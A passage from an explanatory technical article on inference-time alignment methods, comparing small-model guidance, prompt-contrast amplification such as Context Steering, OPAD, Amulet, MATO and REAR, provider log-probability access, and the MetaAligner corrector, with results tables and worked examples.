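| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | – | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | – | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | – | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of up to about 1.7 percentage points (worked example), so no single gain is conclusive. But Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a second guide, Tulu 2 7B, which has a win rate of 9.5% on its own. The search beat both the unguided model and best-of-N in all ten combinations of guide and served model, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

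Choosing the best of four complete answers accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points that Llama 3 70B gains with Zephyr, and for 3.6 of the 4.1 points that GPT-3.5 gains. Searching chunk by chunk adds the rest. GPT-3.5 may have gained less from this search because its chunks were 100 tokens long instead of 30. The longer chunks saved money, because OpenAI's service did not store earlier computation and charged for processing the whole text again with every new chunk.

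Emulated fine-tuning did slightly worse than no guidance in this test, even at the best of four guidance strengths. The served models were already chat-tuned, unlike those in the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues, so they had less to gain from a small model's tuning.

### What the approach assumes

The argument for using a small guide has four premises:

1. The small pair's log-ratio rewards the behaviour the user wants.
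2. The log-ratio remains accurate on text that only a larger model would write.
3. The models share a vocabulary, or there is a way round the difference.
4. The small model's errors do not override the large model's knowledge.

If all four hold, the large model gains the behaviour without losing its own abilities. Each can fail separately.

### Whether tuning taught the guide the right behaviour

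A badly tuned small model passes the wrong change on to the large model it guides. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well very small guides learn.

Their method adapts speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Normally, the program accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, π_large / π_draft) and draws a replacement if it rejects the token. The output then follows the large model's distribution exactly, whatever the draft model prefers. Tuning the draft model would only cause more rejections. Li and colleagues let the tuned small model write the draft but use its untuned version in the check:

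probability of acceptance = min(1, π_large / π_small,untuned)

They also change how the program draws replacements, so that the output approximates emulated fine-tuning. Their proof that this gives the ideal tilted distribution assumes that the products of large-model probabilities and small-model ratios already add up to one. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, these products add up to 0.73, and the method gives Paris a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.78 (worked example).

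Guiding Llama 3 8B with a model of half a billion parameters raised its average reward from 5.63 to 6.14 and increased the time per answer from 6.5 to 10.7 seconds. Best-of-10 scored higher, at 6.37, but took 58.0 seconds per answer.

Preference tuning had improved the guides little. Li and colleagues measured how accurately each guide's implicit reward identified the answers people preferred, where guessing would score 50%. Tuning left one guide at 43%, lowered another from 57% to 54%, and raised the third from 55% to 62%. It also lowered the average reward of two of the guides' own answers.

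Li and colleagues nevertheless report higher rewards for all three large models. The gains were 0.67 for OPT-6.7B and 0.93 for OPT-13B, but these could be noise. Each result comes from a single run, and standard speculative sampling, which should not change the distribution, changed the two models' average rewards by −1.21 and +0.72. The gain of 0.51 for Llama 3 8B is more credible, because standard speculative sampling changed its reward by only 0.11.

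Li and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify how well the guide has been tuned, and that a guide tuned for one task may not work on another. A simple precaution is to check that the small tuned model answers better than its untuned version before using the pair to guide another model.

### Text that the small model would not write

Even a perfectly tuned small model gives a log-ratio based on its own continuations. Emulated fine-tuning is the exact next-token rule from the previous section, except that V describes how the small untuned model, rather than the large one, would finish the answer.

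In that section's example, the large model follows token A with the best answer only 10% of the time, and the exact rule picks A with probability 0.36. Suppose the small untuned model follows A with the best answer half the time. The average exponentiated reward is then 4.5 after A and 3 after B, so emulated fine-tuning picks A with probability 0.60. Its reward minus the KL penalty is 0.74, which is better than no guidance (0.65) but worse than the exact tilt (0.85) (worked example).

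In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for reusing a next-token reward with a new model. If the KL divergence between the old and new models is at most ε, the divergence between their guided versions is at most a constant times √ε. The constant depends on how far the largest exponentiated reward exceeds the average. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the models are similar, but people usually choose a larger model because it behaves differently.

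Rare tokens are another problem. If tuning raises the small model's probability for a technical term from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the method multiplies the large model's probability for it by ten before rescaling, even though neither the tuned nor the untuned small model predicts such terms reliably. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the small tuned model's probabilities unchanged for its least likely tokens. A light filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter ones increased them to about 0.35, so filtering did not clearly help.

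Liu and colleagues' results show what happens as the gap in size grows. They always used 7B guides and also had directly tuned versions of the 13B and 70B models. The table shows how much of the improvement from direct tuning the guide achieved, calculated from their published scores (worked example).

| Task | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 95% | 97% |
| Trivia questions | 84% | 98% |
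| Maths, with a guide tuned for maths | 84% | 76% |
| Maths, with a guide tuned for chat | 77% | 53% |
| Writing Python functions | 71% | 32% |
| Data-science programming | 54% | 28% |

With the larger model, the guide did as well or better on instructions and trivia, but fell further behind direct tuning in maths and programming. This is probably because a small model can learn the form of a good answer about as well as a large one, while a large model learns more from the same training on a difficult skill. The guidance comes from the difference between two 7B models, so it cannot include what only a 70B model would have learned.

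In programming, guiding the large model sometimes gave worse results than using the small one alone. The 7B coding model solved 53.6% of the data-science problems, while the 70B model it guided solved 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a field. Someone who wants good code would do better to use the small coding model directly or tune the large one.

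A small model can sometimes guide a much larger one effectively. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to guide models as large as Llama 3 8B. On summaries of Reddit posts, weak-to-strong search nearly matched direct tuning, even though most of the large models already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2. The guide only has to rank summaries by quality, which can be easier than writing good ones. The test favoured the method, however, because the same automatic reward model labelled the guide's training data and scored the results.

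### Different vocabularies and hidden probabilities

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning need a shared vocabulary or a translation like the one in ALIGNBEAM. Weak-to-strong search needs neither, and it is the only one of these methods that works without the served model's probabilities.

For some tasks, proxy-tuning needs only partial access to the large model's token probabilities. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 gave Liu and colleagues the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions, where only the letters A to D matter. To update the model's knowledge of the news, they trained a 7B guide on articles retrieved for the test questions. Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the guide alone scored only 37.2%. The gain is small given that the articles were chosen for the test. The interface also could not continue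 a partly written answer, so proxy-tuning could not produce longer text.

### The small model's errors and the large model's knowledge

Dividing by the untuned small model removes errors that model already had, but not errors that tuning made worse. Suppose tuning had lowered the small model's probability for Paris from 0.10 to 0.01 and raised its probability for Beijing from 0.40 to 0.94. Emulated fine-tuning would then give Beijing 0.55 and Paris 0.14, although the large model alone gives Paris six times the probability of Beijing.

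Tuning for chat seems to change style and reasoning more than facts. Liu and colleagues compared the 13B model's probabilities before and after guidance on maths problems. Guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. In answers to misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most included "common", as in "is a common myth".

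A large model may keep more of its knowledge when a small model guides it than when it is tuned directly. On questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, the guided 70B model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for Meta's chat version. The chat version gave informative answers only slightly more often, at 93.8% against 92.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it learned earlier, whereas guidance leaves the weights unchanged. But this was only one benchmark, and a guide can also raise a model's truthfulness score by making it more cautious.

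### How strongly and how often to guide

Multiplying the log-ratio by a single number controls the strength of guidance. Liu and colleagues varied this number from 0.2 to 2.0 on the same misleading questions. Truthfulness rose throughout, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions, so the right strength depends on what the user values. Li and colleagues also found that weaker guidance helped in one experiment, where they raised the tuned guide's probabilities to a power when drawing replacement tokens. The best power was below 0.5, although the theoretical value is 1.

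Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, studied how often a guide should act. Their guide is a value model, not a log-ratio. At each step, the program calculates the entropy of the served model's next-token probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when several are about equally likely. If entropy exceeds a threshold, the value model scores the ten most likely tokens and the program adjusts their probabilities. Otherwise the served model continues unguided. The best threshold was usually about 1.0. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.10, so the value model is used roughly when the served model is split between three or more tokens.

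In tests on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens nearly always worked best. Guiding every token brought no further improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. Choosing the tokens at random did worse than choosing them by entropy. When every token was guided, increasing the strength lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models on general instructions, but guidance at fewer tokens could be stronger without this harm. When a 4B guide steered 8B and 14B models, the best share of tokens was often lower still.

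Hu and colleagues scored most answers with a reward model from the same family as the one used to train the guide, which could exaggerate the gains, but a smaller check with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that a model can be confidently wrong. It may have low entropy as it begins to answer a dangerous request, in which case the guide would not act. Harmful prompts produced higher entropy on average in these tests, so the guide acted more often, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens also matter.

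Another option is to decide which tokens matter when training the guide. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model on answers that people preferred or rejected, once with a prompt that asks for helpful answers and once with a prompt that discourages them. A token whose log-probability hardly differs between the two prompts gets a reward of zero. The other tokens get positive rewards in preferred answers and negative rewards in rejected ones. A small model then learns to favour continuations that lead to higher rewards. LLMdoctor combines this model with the large one as in GenARM, raising the small model's probabilities to the power of 0.8.

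Shen and colleagues used one 7B guide to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At 70B, the guided model's length-corrected win rate against the 7B model without preference tuning was 82.5%, about the same as the 82.0% from tuning the 70B model directly. In a separate 7B test, rewarding all tokens instead of only the informative ones lowered the score from 61.0% to 56.6%. Performance peaked at an exponent of 0.8.

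Shen and colleagues argue that earlier methods have a performance ceiling, because strong guidance makes the large model imitate the small one. Their proof covers only the limit of infinitely strong guidance, where the combined model always picks the token the guide scores highest. The proof also applies to their own formula, which has the same form. It doesn't establish a ceiling at moderate strengths, where the large model still influences every choice.

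In that limit, a log-ratio guide instead picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning, even if both small models give it a very low probability. This may be why DeRa, which uses the same kind of difference, produced garbled text at high strengths.

### Reusing a guide on the next model

When a developer releases a better base model, anyone who tuned the old one would normally have to tune again. Chijiwa and colleagues train a guide for reuse from the start. Their reward model gives every token in the vocabulary a number, which they add to the log-probabilities of a fixed base model:

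score(token) = log π_old(token) + r(token)

Training changes only r, using the same example answers and loss as ordinary fine-tuning. To move to a new base model, the user replaces π_old with π_new. An ideal r equals, up to a constant, the log-ratio that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced, so the method can in principle learn anything that ordinary fine-tuning can.

Generation needs one extra model instead of two. With a 7B guide, this reduces the extra computation from about 20% to 10% for a 70B served model, and from 175% to 88% for an 8B one (worked example). In experiments on image and language models, Chijiwa and colleagues found that the method had accuracy comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning, generated outputs faster and used less memory.

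Reuse still requires the old and new models to have the same vocabulary. Chijiwa and colleagues give the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an example of an update that forces people to tune again, but those two families use different vocabularies, so their method would not work there without a step to translate between them. Weak-to-strong search would not need that step, because its guide takes ordinary text as input.

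A new model may also have already learned the guide's behaviour. Most successes with emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning were on untuned models, and Zhou and colleagues found little or no benefit from adding the same difference to chat models. A guide for an individual's unusual preferences could add more, since general training is less likely to have covered them. But these experiments used guides for general qualities and skills, so they don't show how well a small model can learn one person's taste and steer a larger model towards it.

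## Using prompts as the preference signal

A user with an unusual preference can also describe it in the prompt, for example by asking the model to "explain things as you would to a beginner, and keep it short". Several methods start from such a description and try to make the model follow it more closely.

### Writing the preference into the prompt

Consumer assistants mostly work this way. OpenAI gave ChatGPT custom instructions in 2023, and the major assistants have since added preset tones and memories of facts from earlier conversations. These features typically store text and supply it to the model along with the user's next message, so someone who dislikes bullet points only has to say so once.

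Pan and colleagues describe URIAL, which uses one general instruction and three example answers to bring an untuned model close to the performance of tuned ones. But they note that long prompts may not fit in the model's context window or may change how it interprets the request. Luo and colleagues say that when a prompt contains several preferences, a model may follow some and neglect others, and that users can do little with words to control how much each one counts.

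A model can also stop following a preference as a conversation goes on. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 67.0 for following a stated preference when the question came straight after it. The score fell to 13.3 with five other turns in between, and to 4.0 with a hundred. A product that repeats the stored preference with each new message should avoid much of this loss.

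### The contrast signal

To see what a preference changes, a program can run the served model twice on the same text, once with the preference c in the prompt and once without it. The contrast signal of an answer is

contrast(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

This is the log-ratio from earlier methods, with a prompted model in place of a tuned one, so it can also score unfinished text.

Bayes' rule explains what the signal measures. The probability that the writer had preference c, given the answer, is

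P(c | x, y) = P(c | x) · π(y | x, c) / π(y | x)

Taking logarithms gives

contrast(y) = log P(c | x, y) − log P(c | x)

The signal is therefore the amount by which the answer raises the log-probability that its writer was following the preference.

This reading assumes that the unprompted model behaves like an average over all possible preferences, weighted by how likely each one is. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) builds this assumption into its derivation. Suppose the only preferences are "concise" and "detailed", each with probability 0.5, and an answer has probability 0.06 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The average is 0.04, so the ratio for "concise" is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and the answer raises the probability of "concise" from 0.5 to 0.75. But a chat model that receives no preference usually writes in a default style, not a randomly chosen one. If it gave the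 same answer a probability of 0.01, the ratio would be 6 and the formula would put the probability of "concise" at 3, which is impossible. The signal would still show which answers the prompt makes more likely, but not the probability of the preference.

Comparing two opposite prompts removes the need for the assumption, because π(y | x) cancels. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, recommend such pairs for a different reason. The statement "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes every scientific answer more likely, because it also indicates that the topic is science. Subtracting the prediction for "I am of high STEM proficiency" leaves only the difference in proficiency.

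He and colleagues also tested how well the signal identifies the context behind a text. They took hateful tweets that implied a message without stating it, put each of a few candidate messages in the prompt, and chose the one that made the tweet most likely. With two candidates, this method was right for 82% of tweets about Black people, compared with 50% when they asked a language model to classify the tweets and 88% for human readers. For tweets about Muslims, the method was right for 60.5%, no better than the 62% from asking the model.

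Even when the signal is reliable, text can point to a preference without satisfying it. For example, an answer that opens with "Since you're a beginner" is strong evidence that the writer was addressing a beginner, but the explanation that follows may be no easier to understand.

### Amplifying the contrast

Using the contrast as a reward with β = 1 turns the unprompted model into the prompted one, so it achieves nothing that a prompt does not. Anything extra has to come from making the contrast count for more. Context Steering does this at every token:

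new logits = prompted logits + λ · (prompted logits − unprompted logits)

At λ = 0 this is plain prompting, and at λ = −1 the preference has no effect. The formula is the same as DeRa's, except that the preference comes from the prompt instead of from tuning.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 explains Newton's second law to a user who writes "I am a toddler". With plain prompting, the explanation uses a toy car. At λ = 3, the response includes giggling, shouting "WOWZA!" and pretending to bounce the child on a knee. The worked example in the table uses invented probabilities for three possible next words to show how this can happen.

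| | "force" | "push" | "Wowza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the preference | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Plain prompting, λ = 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| λ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| λ = 3 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

"Push" is the sensible choice for a toddler, and moderate amplification favours it. But the prompt multiplied the probability of "Wowza" by 20 and that of "push" only by 2, so strong amplification favours "Wowza". He and colleagues report that λ values of 4 or more typically cause numerical problems.

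Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, reach nearly the same rule from a different starting point. Their method, OPAD, treats the contrast on the current and previous tokens as a reward and tilts the prompted model by it. The previous token's contrast is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is

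next-token probability ∝ π(token | x, c) · (π(token | x, c) / π(token | x))^(1/β)

which is Context Steering with λ = 1/β (worked example).

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing each token as a small optimisation problem and updates the probabilities dozens of times before picking one. Each update rewards difference from the model's distribution without the preference prompt, and penalises moving far from the distribution with the prompt or from the previous step. The updates have an exact formula, so the loop takes little computation.

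But those updates only add and average log-probabilities, so the result is always the prompted distribution plus some multiple of the contrast. Amulet is therefore also equivalent to Context Steering, with a λ that depends on the number of updates. Under Zhang and colleagues' settings, λ never levels off. The table gives the equivalent values, and those for OPAD and Amulet are worked examples.

| Method | Equivalent λ |
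|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0 |
| OPAD, personal preferences (β = 2) | 0.5 |
| OPAD, general preferences (β = 1) | 1 |
| Context Steering, highest value in the user study | 3 |
| Amulet, 20 iterations | 3.5 |
| Amulet, 40 to 80 iterations | 4.2 to 4.9 |

Zhang and colleagues found that Amulet usually did best with 40 to 80 iterations and got worse with more. They suspect the method overfits a signal that only approximates the user's real preference. The table suggests a simpler description, that more iterations mean stronger amplification.

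In Linear Alignment, Gao and colleagues approximate the unknown value of an answer with a linear function near the model's current output. Under this approximation, the best change of a limited size is in the direction in which the value rises fastest. For that direction, they use the difference between the model's outputs with and without the preference prompt. The simplest version of the derivation divides this difference by its length, so the size of the step depends on the chosen limit and not on how much the preference matters for the current token.

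### How far to amplify

He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how well 70 film descriptions were personalised to a stated taste. The ratings rose with λ, with a correlation of 0.67, but participants did not rate the descriptions' overall quality. One prompt asked for a description of *Blade Runner 2049*, a serious science-fiction film, for someone who enjoys comedies. With plain prompting, the model wrote that this person might not find the film funny. At the highest λ, it described humorous exchanges and a campy performance that provides comic relief. The second description is more personalised but a worse guide to the film. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3.

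OPAD's results show the drawback more directly, because GPT-4 Turbo compared whole answers. On preferences tied to fields such as business and literature, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% at β = 2. It won 57.0% and lost 18.8% at β = 1, and won 39.0% and lost 48.8% at β = 0.5, which is equivalent to λ = 2.

Amulet nevertheless did well in its own tests, at much higher strengths. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of four models, four sets of questions and four one-word preferences, such as "creative" and "concise", and scored the answers with a reward model. Amulet scored highest in 75% of the 64 combinations and plain prompting in 2%. For creative answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.33 with no stated preference, 0.34 with plain prompting and 0.56 with Amulet. Surprisingly, asking for creativity made almost no difference to the score, so the reward model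 may not measure what the user asked for. GPT-4o also preferred Amulet's answers, although it was judging how well they met the single stated preference.

### One prompt for each objective

Each of these methods amplifies a single prompt. If a user wants an answer to be expert, accessible, brief and friendly, the contrast signal mixes the four preferences, and amplifying it strengthens whichever one already has the largest effect. MATO, a method Luo and colleagues published in May 2026, gives each preference its own prompt and works in three stages at every token.

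First, the served model predicts the next token once under each preference, once under all of them together, and once under none. For each preference k, the program sums the contrast over the text so far to get an accumulated reward Rₖ.

Second, it shifts weight towards preferences with low accumulated rewards:

wₖ = startₖ · exp(−Rₖ / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all preferences)

Here startₖ is the weight the user requested, and τ controls how far the weights can move. Suppose two preferences start at 0.5 each and have accumulated rewards of 2 and 0. With τ = 2, the multipliers are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(0) = 1, so the new weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. A very large τ leaves the user's weights unchanged, while a very small one puts all the weight on the preference with the lowest accumulated reward, as worst-case objectives do.

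Third, the program combines the predictions into a merged distribution,

π′(token) ∝ π(token | all preferences) · π(token | c₁)^w₁ · π(token | c₂)^w₂ · …

and amplifies its difference from the unprompted model with 80 updates of the kind that Amulet uses. MATO's settings make these updates much gentler than Amulet's. They are equivalent to a single Context Steering step with λ of about 0.93, and further updates could never take it above 1 (worked example).

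The merged formula also makes likely tokens even more likely, an effect unrelated to preferences. If every prompt gives a token the same probability, the formula squares that probability before rescaling, and the updates bring the exponent to almost three. In a worked example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.005. With random sampling, this makes the text more predictable, much as a lower temperature would, and could account for some of MATO's improvement.

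The weight rule assumes that a low accumulated reward means a neglected preference, but the contrast measures how much a prompt changes the answer, not how good the answer is. If the served model is already polite, asking for politeness changes little, so Rₖ stays near zero and the rule gives politeness more weight at the expense of preferences that the answer satisfies less well. Luo and colleagues checked the signal against scores from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified the best-served and worst-served preferences with 76% to 83% accuracy, so the assumption is usually reasonable but far from certain.

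Sums also grow with the length of an answer. At τ = 1, the setting in the experiments, a gap of 5 between two accumulated rewards turns equal weights into 99% and 1% (worked example). An early imbalance can therefore dominate for a long time. In a small test with 100 questions, replacing the sum with a moving average that gradually discounts earlier tokens raised the average score slightly, from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5.

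With the full MATO method, 27% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, met all four of the user's preferences. This fell to 26% with fixed weights, 24% without the repeated updates and 21% without either. Shifting the weights therefore contributed less than the repeated updates did, although it also raised the average score of the worst-served preference from 1.80 to 1.87.

### Using the contrast to choose between answers

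REAR, from June 2026, leaves the token probabilities alone. It samples several answers and uses the contrast to choose one. Zhang and colleagues assume that a model following a preference prompt is already maximising the sum of two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the preference. To make the preference count more, they rescale the second reward. The unknown terms are the same for every candidate and drop out, which leaves a score that the served model can compute itself. Without the optional discount for later tokens, it is

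score(y) = log π(y | x) + m · contrast(y)

At m = 1, the score is the answer's log-probability under plain prompting. Zhang and colleagues use m = 20, equivalent to a λ of 19 in Context Steering. A value that high would ruin the text if it were applied at each token during generation. It is safer here because the model writes each candidate normally and the score only ranks them, so an answer full of "Wowza" can win only if the model produces it without steering. Results varied little for values of m between 3 and 50.

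The tests, run on Qwen2.5-7B, compared two versions of REAR with the model's ordinary answers. One version picks the best of 16 complete answers. The other builds answers step by step, keeping the highest-scoring branches, and uses about the same amount of computation.

| | Ordinary answer | Best of 16 | Tree search | Amulet | Linear Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting a stated preference | 67.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 68.5 | 64.2 |
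| Choosing the option that fits an implied preference | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| Writing an answer that fits an implied preference | 12.0 | 16.2 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Following detailed, case-specific preferences | 75.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 75.6 |

The ordinary answers also had the preference in their context, so this compares REAR with plain prompting, although REAR uses many times more computation. Asking the model itself to judge the 16 answers used at least as much computation but raised the first score only to 69.0, so most of the gain comes from the contrast. REAR also beat a separately trained reward model on three of four tasks when each was used to pick the best of 16 answers.

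The method also helped in longer conversations, but scores still fell as the conversations grew. Tree search raised the score from 13.3 to 33.4 with five turns between the preference and the question, but only from 4.0 to 7.2 with a hundred turns. If the preference no longer affects the model's predictions, the method has little contrast to use.

### Moving the contrast inside the model

The difference between a prompted and an unprompted model also appears in its activations. To build a steering vector, a developer runs the model on a set of texts with and without the preference, averages the activations at one layer in each case and subtracts:

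v = average activation with the preference − average activation without it

During generation, the program adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer. Once the vector exists, each token needs only one run of the model, and the preference takes up no space in the prompt. However, later layers transform the change in complicated ways, so no simple formula gives its effect on the probabilities.

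Pan and colleagues describe two variants. PICA starts an answer with examples in the prompt, extracts a vector from the model's activations and then continues without the examples. PAS, a 2024 method for matching individual personality traits, searches for both the direction and the size of the change, using only a little data about the person.

### Does any of this beat plain prompting?

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used 945 questions, each with four preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the table shows the share of answers that scored at least 3 on all four. For methods designed for a single preference, they put all four preference descriptions in one prompt.

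| | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference stated | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Plain prompting | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Linear Alignment | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.72 | – |
| Context Steering | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | – |
| Amulet | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.60 | – |
| OPAD | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
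| MATO | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

On the 8B models, plain prompting provides most of the benefit. It adds 32 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 27 on Qwen3-8B, and MATO adds another 7 and 5. Context Steering and Amulet do worse than prompting on both models. Amulet did best on Llama-3.1-8B in its own tests, but here it scores slightly below the same model with no stated preference. Strong amplification seems to work much better for a single word such as "creative" than for four detailed requirements that may conflict.

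MATO's lead over prompting also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same test, prompting and MATO tied at 0.42 on Llama-3.1-8B, and MATO led by 0.51 to 0.47 on Qwen3-8B. Each share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (worked example), so the one-point difference between MATO and OPAD on Qwen3-8B could easily be chance. The drop in usefulness with OPAD is clearer. When GPT-4o rated how well the Llama-3.1-8B answers met the original request, OPAD scored 3.58, compared with 4.06 for prompting and 4.11 for MATO.

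The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Amplification should matter less as models get better at following instructions, and Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in the 2023 Vicuna models. With the 7B model, OPAD beat plain prompting on personal preferences in 56.0% of comparisons and lost in 7.5%, while with the 33B model it won 39.5% and lost 12.5%. But in Luo and colleagues' test, the gains were larger on Qwen3-32B than on either 8B model. With prompting, 22% of answers fell short on at least one preference, compared with 12% with OPAD and 10% with MATO. GPT-4o was the only judge in that test, and the best current models are far more capable than any of these, so it's unclear how much room for improvement prompting now leaves.

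The number of preferences may matter as much as the strength of the model. With two preferences, prompting averaged 4.31 out of 5 and MATO 4.33. With six, they averaged 3.51 and 3.88, and with ten, 2.97 and 3.15. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that prompting may be better for two to four preferences when speed is important.

Another reason to go beyond prompting is to control how objectives are weighted. Luo and colleagues varied the requested balance of helpfulness and humour in steps of 20 percentage points. Prompting and OPAD scored well on the two reward models, but their results were unevenly spread, so changing the numbers in the prompt did not reliably change the balance. MATO gave a better spread because its weights act directly on the probabilities. Models trained for the two objectives responded smoothly to the weights, but their rewards were generally lower.

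The extra computation is substantial. OPAD and Context Steering need two predictions per token, so they take about twice as long as plain generation. With four preferences, MATO needs six. Luo and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per token for prompting and 0.24 seconds for MATO when it made its predictions one after another. Making them in parallel cut MATO's time to 0.12 seconds but did not reduce the computation. A fairer test would give plain prompting the same amount of computation, for example by sampling six answers and choosing one with REAR's score, but MATO's comparison did not include this baseline.

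Prompting also works without access to the served model's probabilities, but it sends the provider any personal information in the prompt. *CoSteer* (2025) avoids this by keeping that information on the user's device. A small local model computes the contrast between its predictions with and without the information, and the result steers a large model in the cloud. *CoSteer* treats the large model's performance with the full personal context as close to the best achievable, and reports that its method often approaches or exceeds it.

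## Rewriting or selecting finished answers

Methods that work on finished answers can be used with the widest range of models, because they need only text. A program can pass an answer to a second model for rewriting, or request several answers and keep one. The user can keep the same rewriter or reward model after switching to a new served model, though it may help a stronger model less, because better answers need less correction.

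### What providers reveal

Methods that change token probabilities need access that the largest providers have been withdrawing. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the log-probability of each token written and of up to five alternatives. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lack this option. A contributor to the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says this has been the case since o1-preview, the first of these models. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the GPT-5 series' error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5 rule still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return log-probabilities.

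Google moved in the opposite direction for a while, announcing log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the platform had begun rejecting requests for log-probabilities for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). These are users' reports, and access could change again. As of 2025, Anthropic's interface for Claude did not offer log-probabilities.

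Even when such an option works, it returns only a few alternatives from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Models with downloadable weights give full access, but for the strongest closed models the practical choices are prompting, weak-to-strong search and the methods below.

### MetaAligner: correcting towards a stated objective

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, train a separate model to edit an answer towards objectives that the prompt describes in words. Their data starts as ordinary comparisons. Each item has a question, two answers, and a label for every objective that shows which answer is better or that they tie. A program sorts the objectives into those on which answer A wins, those on which B wins, and ties. It then writes up to three training examples:

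- Edit B to make it better on the objectives where A wins. The target is A.
- Edit A to make it better on the objectives where B wins. The target is B.
- Edit B to make it equal on the tied objectives. The target is A.

Suppose A is the more helpful answer to a question about sleeping pills and B the more harmless one. The corrector learns from this pair to turn B into A when the prompt specifies helpfulness, and A into B when it specifies harmlessness. The right edit depends on the description in the prompt, so a single fixed idea of a good answer would not fit the data. The program also shuffles the order of the descriptions so that the corrector learns to handle them in any combination.

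Training has three steps. The corrector first learns to copy answers unchanged, then trains on the ties, and finally on the pairs with a winner. The loss is the ordinary one for learning from examples:

−log (corrector's probability of the better answer, given the question, the worse answer and the objectives)

Training uses the worse answer in place of a draft from an unknown served model, so it never involves the served model itself. Leaving out the ties lowered the average win rate by about 3.5 percentage points on each of two datasets, while leaving out the copying step lowered it by less than one point.

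The served model answers as usual. The corrector then reads the question, the answer and the list of objectives, and writes a new answer. A user can choose which objectives to list, but MetaAligner has no numerical setting for how much each one counts, so someone who wants a 70/30 balance can't ask for it directly. Yang and colleagues regard the lack of weights as an advantage, since badly chosen weights can ruin one objective.

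### What MetaAligner gains

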